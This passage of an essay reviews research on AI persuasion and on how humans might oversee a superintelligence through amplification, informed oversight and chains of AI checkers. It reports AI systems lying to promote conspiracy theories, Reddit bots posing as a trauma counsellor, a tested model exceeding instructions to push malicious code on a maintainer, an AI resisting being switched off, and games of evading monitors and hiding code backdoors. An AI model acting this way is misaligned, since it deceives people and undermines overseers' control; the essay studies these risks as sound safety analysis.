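*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that such conversations also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about events still in the news, when there is much less evidence to cite. People who had discussed the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were later less receptive to theories about the second.

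In all these experiments the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, so the results don't show that persuasion favors truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o to argue for or against it and allowed it to lie. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false.

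In the test of a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, people's average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. People also rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger.

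The AI was more likely to cause large shifts in belief when it argued for the truth. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, and 7% when it argued for it. Suppose an AI moves a listener by that much, and she thinks it was equally likely to be arguing for the true side or the false side. She should then be about 70% confident that it moved her towards the truth, since 16/(16 + 7) is about 0.7. Smaller shifts wouldn't give her this reassurance, because they were, if anything, more common when the AI argued for the theory.

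The false beliefs were also easy to correct. One participant started out 49% sure that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99% sure after the conversation. In a second conversation, he learned which claims had been false, and he ended at 10%. On average, the correction left people about six points more sceptical than at the start. But it came immediately, from researchers who admitted that their own AI had misled people, and someone correcting a real campaign would have neither advantage.

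Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments gave truth a much clearer advantage. The AI still lowered belief in a theory by 11.0 points when arguing against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Whoever controls an AI can therefore make its persuasion follow the truth to some extent, but can also choose not to.

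Even the restricted AI made people slightly more likely to believe things that were mostly false, although software rated only 5.9% of its claims as clearly false. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. A superintelligence that made only true claims would know far more truths than GPT-4o, so it would have many more to choose from to mislead people with.

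### Getting people to listen

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use to see what happens when people choose their own topics (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). After a month of getting used to it, 3,160 people continued for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued with them about basic income.

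The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Nine trials of conversations against conspiracy theories averaged 0.45. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have gained about one percentage point and the open conversation 21.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. The average effect on everyone is

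$$\text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

With the secret instructions, the chatbot's argument reached about 51% of people, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.07. Reaching everybody would have doubled the overall effect, but the open conversation would still have had about five times as much effect. A passing remark is a much weaker message than a whole conversation, and people often had weeks to forget it. People also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

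Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the November 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending, but Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, since polls miss for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements may persuade no better than others. His figures on text messages are stronger evidence. In one campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters, only 1.7% of the people contacted replied. Even if all of them had moved 13 points, the average shift across everyone contacted would have been about 0.2 points.

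In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform politics. It may have grown since, because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

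In nearly all of these experiments, each listener heard from only one persuader. In an election, both sides can use AI, so a voter persuaded by one side's chatbot might be pushed back by the other's.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, about 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. There was no detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if an effect lasts for months, people weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That seems right, but the argument applies only to the 1.9 points that remained.

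In one troubling case outside the laboratory, researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that its accounts did better than about 98% of human users and lied about who they were, for instance posing as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. In October 2026, Linch guessed that AI systems overall were somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broadest sense, which includes building relationships and starting movements.

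### What more capable systems might do

Present systems may have gained most of the persuasiveness they can from writing more. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the AI's 1,900 words would take up eight of the 14 minutes, and people can't read much faster. Increasing computing power alone may not make AI much more persuasive either. In the 2025 study, using ten times as much in training added only about 1.6 points. A far more persuasive AI would need some other advantage, and the updates to GPT-4o show that a change in training can add more persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

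In a second article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders without finding any magic words. It would have to be better than Bill Clinton at politics, for example, or the best diplomats at diplomacy. These people succeeded through years of relationships, a sense of what others wanted, and influence over what each group expected the others to do. Experiments in which strangers have a single text conversation don't measure any of this. Later systems could be very good at this kind of persuasion even if present ones are poor at it, and the existing experiments would give little warning.

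*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such an AI could influence a person's close allies and social media, much as the politician's AI in the earlier example shaped the reports and letters that reached her. The midterm elections provide little evidence about this, because no AI had that kind of reach. But the prediction depends as much on control over information as on skill in argument, and governments and companies could refuse to give an AI that control.

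The persuasion that researchers have measured so far falls far short of an ability to persuade a chosen person of anything. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. More than half still didn't support it, even though the debaters had picked the proposals they thought they could argue for best and participants lost nothing by agreeing. We can't tell from an average shift of 13 points whether a particular official who knew the stakes would release a dangerous AI.

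An AI may not need to persuade any particular person. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes an incident from its own testing. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. If that maintainer refused, the model could try others.

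## Must people become smarter to understand a superintelligence?

The maintainer in that incident could protect the project only by recognising what the code did. AI systems already write code and proofs that almost nobody can follow. Some people conclude from this that humans must become smarter before they can rely on a superintelligence.

The strongest version of this claim is that people can check a superintelligence only if they are as intelligent as it is. It resembles the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. According to IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, the law requires a controller to have at least as wide a range of responses as the system it controls. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who sees her opponent's move first can always win, but only if she can play all three moves, because without scissors she can't beat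 paper.

A judge has an easier job than a controller because she can give the same answer, "no", to every plan she doesn't understand. She can also accept some claims without matching the speaker's abilities, as the colour-blind friend did when he tested a claim about colours he couldn't see. So the strong version is false as a general rule. Ashby also thought tools could make up for a person's limited range of responses. But a judge who refuses everything she can't follow or test will refuse many of a superintelligence's best ideas.

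### The alchemist's problem

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a weaker claim in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people could solve the alignment problem in principle, but aren't yet smart enough to be relied on when they think they have solved it. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell knowing how to turn lead into gold from merely thinking they knew, though the two ought to feel different.

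Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed solutions to alignment would work, and that researchers believe in 90% of the ones that would work and 2% of the ones that wouldn't. Out of 100,000 proposals, they would believe in 90 that work and 1,998 that don't, so only about 4% of the proposals they believed in would work. If ten times as many proposals worked but researchers were no better at judging them, that share would rise to only 31%. To reach 90% without better proposals, they would have to believe in only about one in 10,000 of the bad ones.

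Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein could understand a superintelligence. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Einstein found general relativity from very little evidence, which suggests to Yudkowsky and Soares that a good enough mind needs fewer corrections from experiment.

The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. Newton spent decades on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Both were superb at finding true theories, but neither could reliably tell in advance which of his own theories were true. Chemists eventually abandoned alchemy by weighing their ingredients and products, not by becoming cleverer than Newton. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nobody can safely learn about superintelligence by trial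 and error, and that enhanced people might be better than Newton at judging their own theories. That is possible, but greater intelligence may not bring better judgement about one's own ideas.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhancing people to asking an AI to solve alignment, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. Enhanced humans would start with ordinary human motives. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, then give many enhanced researchers years or decades to work on the problem, rather than have those researchers race AI companies.

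### Benson-Tilsen's case for amplification

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment before turning to human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes a broader case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. (X-risk means existential risk.) The first reason he lists is that Yudkowsky recommends it, so on this point he is deferring to someone else's judgment, like Hardwig's layperson.

He then applies Bostrom's reversal test. Making people less intelligent probably wouldn't lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were the safest level. So making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

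His other main argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People can learn to build powerful AI through many failed attempts, but they may have only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Extra intelligence should therefore help people make AI safe more than it helps them build it recklessly. He adds that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people obviously smarter than them.

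In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), Benson-Tilsen collects reasons he might be wrong, though he doesn't believe all of them. Theoretical AI research depends heavily on difficult ideas, so smarter people might speed it up a lot. They might speed up regulation less, because it depends more on explaining known dangers and giving politicians time to absorb them. Even if alignment research also went faster, dangerous AI might still arrive first.

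These objections weaken his reversal test. If intelligence speeds up AI research more than it speeds up regulation, a slightly less intelligent humanity might have been safer, so the first step of the test isn't obvious.

### What the methods could do, and when

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen compares several ways to reach his goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in thinking ability. That would be a score of 205 on the usual IQ scale, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance.

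| Method | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- |
| Selecting or editing the genes of a future child | Nobody can reliably put an engineered cell into the chemical state a healthy embryo needs, and the child has to grow up |
| Editing genes in an adult's brain | The edits are hard to deliver, and even optimistically would add only two or three standard deviations |
| Linking parts of a brain, or two brains, with electrodes | Implants have fewer than 10,000 connections when more than a million may be necessary, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
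| Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | Scientists don't understand the slower processes in neurons, and the copy's values might change |

He expects gene selection to work. Genetic scores explain a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, so choosing a genome with a score *s* standard deviations above average should raise IQ by about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{9}} \times s = \tfrac{s}{3}$$

standard deviations. He thinks future methods could reach *s* = 10, which would add 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. If these children's scores varied around their new average as much as other people's do, about one in 8,000 would reach his goal. This assumes that the scores still work for combinations of genes that no living person has, which nobody has tested.

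Parents can already buy a much weaker version. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (December 2026) describes Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts their intelligence. Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, although organisations dispute the model's accuracy. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, choosing the top embryo instead of a random one would gain about seven points, or half a standard deviation.

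A child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. If superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it hadn't arrived after 25 years would be 28%. At 10% a year, it would be 7%. Benson-Tilsen accepts that gene selection is almost useless if AI arrives within 15 years. He argues that a pause in AI development would be wasted unless someone used the time to prepare a lasting solution. He also expects methods for making adults smarter to take decades, because each experiment could last months or years and nobody knows which method would work.

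### Who would check the enhanced people?

If some researchers were made smarter, everyone else would still have to decide whether to believe them. An ordinary citizen who can't follow the researchers' argument that an AI is safe is no better off than one who can't follow the AI's own argument. One critic has argued that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should be just as uneasy about humans with IQs above 300 who still have the ordinary desire for status.

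Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, while an AI trained to sound human could have entirely different motives. This is a good reason to trust such people more than an AI, but not a guarantee, since ordinary humans also lie and seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might reasonably fear a power grab, and recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

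Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone could limit the technology to good people for long, and thinks it would be wrong to try. In Hardwig's account, scientists stay honest partly because their colleagues can expose cheating. Wide access would benefit the rest of humanity in a similar way, because thousands of enhanced people with different interests could expose one another's dishonesty. But it would also give the technology to people who want to build dangerous AI faster.

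Even if the enhanced people were trustworthy, they might not keep up with AI. A person with an IQ of 205 would still have one brain and need sleep, while AI could keep improving. The best answer to this objection is that they would only have to work out once how to build a superintelligence that people could trust, rather than check everything it said. That task doesn't necessarily get harder as AI improves, though it might be too hard even for enhanced people.

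### Making the judge better informed

Christiano has tried to improve the judge without changing anyone's brain. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, he points out that an agent can have trouble overseeing a less intelligent one. For example, a student might copy an obscure painting and present it as original work. Her teacher paints far better, but could detect the copy only by knowing that one painting among millions. Seeing where the student got the idea would help the teacher much more than greater intelligence would.

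As in the guarded diamond example, an AI rewarded for actions that seem good can earn more reward by choosing actions that the overseer overrates. To prevent this, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows that is relevant to the action.

Research on whether an AI would let people switch it off has run into a similar problem. Earlier theory assumed that people know everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may do better by preventing the person from switching it off. For example, a surgical robot that has noticed internal bleeding might stop the surgeon from switching it off because she hasn't seen the bleeding and can't take it into account, however well she reasons.

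Christiano gave the overseer's side of this a more exact definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He imagines a question-answering system, such as a person with many AI assistants, that has to know at least as much as the AI it oversees. Write *A* for the system's beliefs and *C* for any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the AI. An outsider with expectations *E* should then find that

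$$E[X \mid \Phi(A,C)] = E\big[A(X) \mid \Phi(A,C)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity *X*, where *A*(*X*) is the system's estimate of *X* and Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, once the outsider knows what the system believes, learning what the AI believes shouldn't change the outsider's mind.

Suppose the assisted person says a drug will help 60% of patients, and a doctor then learns that the AI privately expects it to help 20%. The condition holds only if the doctor would stay at 60%, because lowering her estimate would mean she thinks the AI knows something the assisted person doesn't. Christiano calls a method of building overseers "ascription universal" if its overseers can meet this condition for any AI, ideally using only slightly more computing power than the AI. *Nuances with ascription universality* describes the idea as a way to formalise honesty,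 since nobody could learn more from a system by studying it than by asking it.

The definition depends on whose expectations it uses. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice couldn't meet it from his point of view unless he thought she knew everything he knows. Even if the debate met the definition, he would have a reason not to expect a trick but no proof that there won't be one.

### How assistants are meant to help

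Jan Leike explains the need for assistants in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI progress lets AI do harder tasks, but doesn't make people able to evaluate harder tasks without help. One proposal for providing that help, iterated amplification, works roughly as follows:

1. A person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant.
2. Developers train a new assistant to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together.
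3. The person works with copies of the new assistant on harder questions, and the process repeats.

If each question splits into ten easier ones, four levels of splitting produce 11,111 questions. A person who spent 15 minutes on each would need about a year and a half of full-time work. Eight levels would produce 111 million questions and take almost 14,000 years. Fast assistants could do most of this work, so the judge's effective ability could grow enormously without any change to her brain.

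Whether that is enough depends on how the AI reaches its conclusions. Christiano thinks deduction is the easier case. If the AI has learned that Bob's eyes twitch when he lies, the team can test this rule on the same data and then follow the AI's deductions. If the AI simulates every atom in a room, the team also has to work out which atoms make up Bob before it can learn about him from the simulation.

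Reasoning is harder to understand when it works but nobody can say why. Christiano imagines an AI that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to fixed rules. The team can see that the predictions are good, but it also has to find out what the other numbers in the table refer to and whether to trust them. He thinks a sophisticated enough team could probably do this by looking for the simplest explanation of the AI's success, though he calls the argument speculative. An alien concept would be even harder to understand if no explanation of it could be broken into pieces that a human can follow.

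The team would also have to know whether the AI was giving true answers only to earn trust it meant to exploit. In 2019 Christiano thought none of his practical proposals would work without further ideas. Almost three years later, he and his colleagues were still looking for a way to make the AI guarding the diamond report what it knew.

Such a method would make intelligence amplification much less necessary. Tools that turn an AI's activations into text are a step toward one, but they still miss too much to give a judge everything the AI knows.

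### Does trust pass up a chain?

A person might oversee a superintelligence indirectly, by checking an AI slightly more capable than herself, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. Christiano relies on a similar idea when an AI designs a new way of reasoning. People can trust the new method if they trust the AI and the AI has good reason to trust the method.

Suppose the chain has ten links and each check succeeds 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that they all succeed is

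$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the whole chain fails 40% of the time. If all the links fail in the same cases, the chain succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two ever fail together, it succeeds only 50% of the time. One failure is enough to ruin the chain, because a dishonest AI that gets through will then do the checking at the next link and can approve another dishonest one.

By comparison, US regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. A ten-link chain would fail that rarely only if each link failed at most about once in 100,000 times.

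In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often such checks would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They measured general ability with chess-style Elo ratings, based on which of two models' answers people prefer. If one model is rated 400 points above another, people should prefer its answer about ten times in 11. For each game, they estimated how skill at each role rises with general ability, then calculated how often the best chain could control a system 400 points above the first Guard.

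| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after hearing two opposing debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer notices hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

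The success rates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. The estimate for debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though debate seems much safer than the other games. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate approaches 50%.

In other, more encouraging results, stronger debaters were no better at fooling a judge, and stronger judges were harder to fool. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as Houdini because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. But the backdoors were simple, and a person would often notice them.

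The figures are rough estimates. The 14 models spanned only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues had to extrapolate to a gap of 400. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved because a prompt told them to. Wargames may also test storytelling more than escape. A language model narrated the game and decided who won, and in 12% of games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

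### When more links help

Engels and colleagues' mathematics may be more useful than the game results, because it shows when a chain can beat a single check. Suppose the target system is 800 points above the first checker, and that a checker catches a system of equal ability ten times in 11. Suppose also that skill at checking and skill at evading both rise point for point with general ability. With *n* equal links, the chance that every check succeeds is

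$$\left(1 + 10^{\,(800/n \,-\, 400)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

| Links | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all of them succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Going from one link to four helps because each checker faces a smaller gap. Beyond four, each added link makes the checks only slightly more reliable and adds another check that could fail. Four links work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three.

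If checkers had no advantage over systems of equal ability, a single check would succeed 1.0% of the time and a chain of two only 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single check is always best in that case. Dividing a large gap in ability into small steps therefore doesn't help when checking is no easier than deceiving. The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth over how easy it is to check work matters for every check in the chain.

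The same formula roughly estimates how much it would help to make people smarter. If the first checker were 100 points more capable, the best chain would succeed 38% of the time instead of 33%. That gain is worthwhile, but giving every checker an extra advantage would help more. If checkers caught their equals 99 times in 100, a chain of five links would succeed about 88% of the time.

Any such chain of checkers has to begin with people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can't reliably recognise a solution to alignment, so they shouldn't choose the first AI because its theory of alignment convinces them. They could instead choose an AI only slightly more capable than themselves, give it tasks with known answers, and look for signs that it hides what it knows. That takes less insight than solving alignment, though an AI that deceived them at this stage could mislead every checker above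 it.
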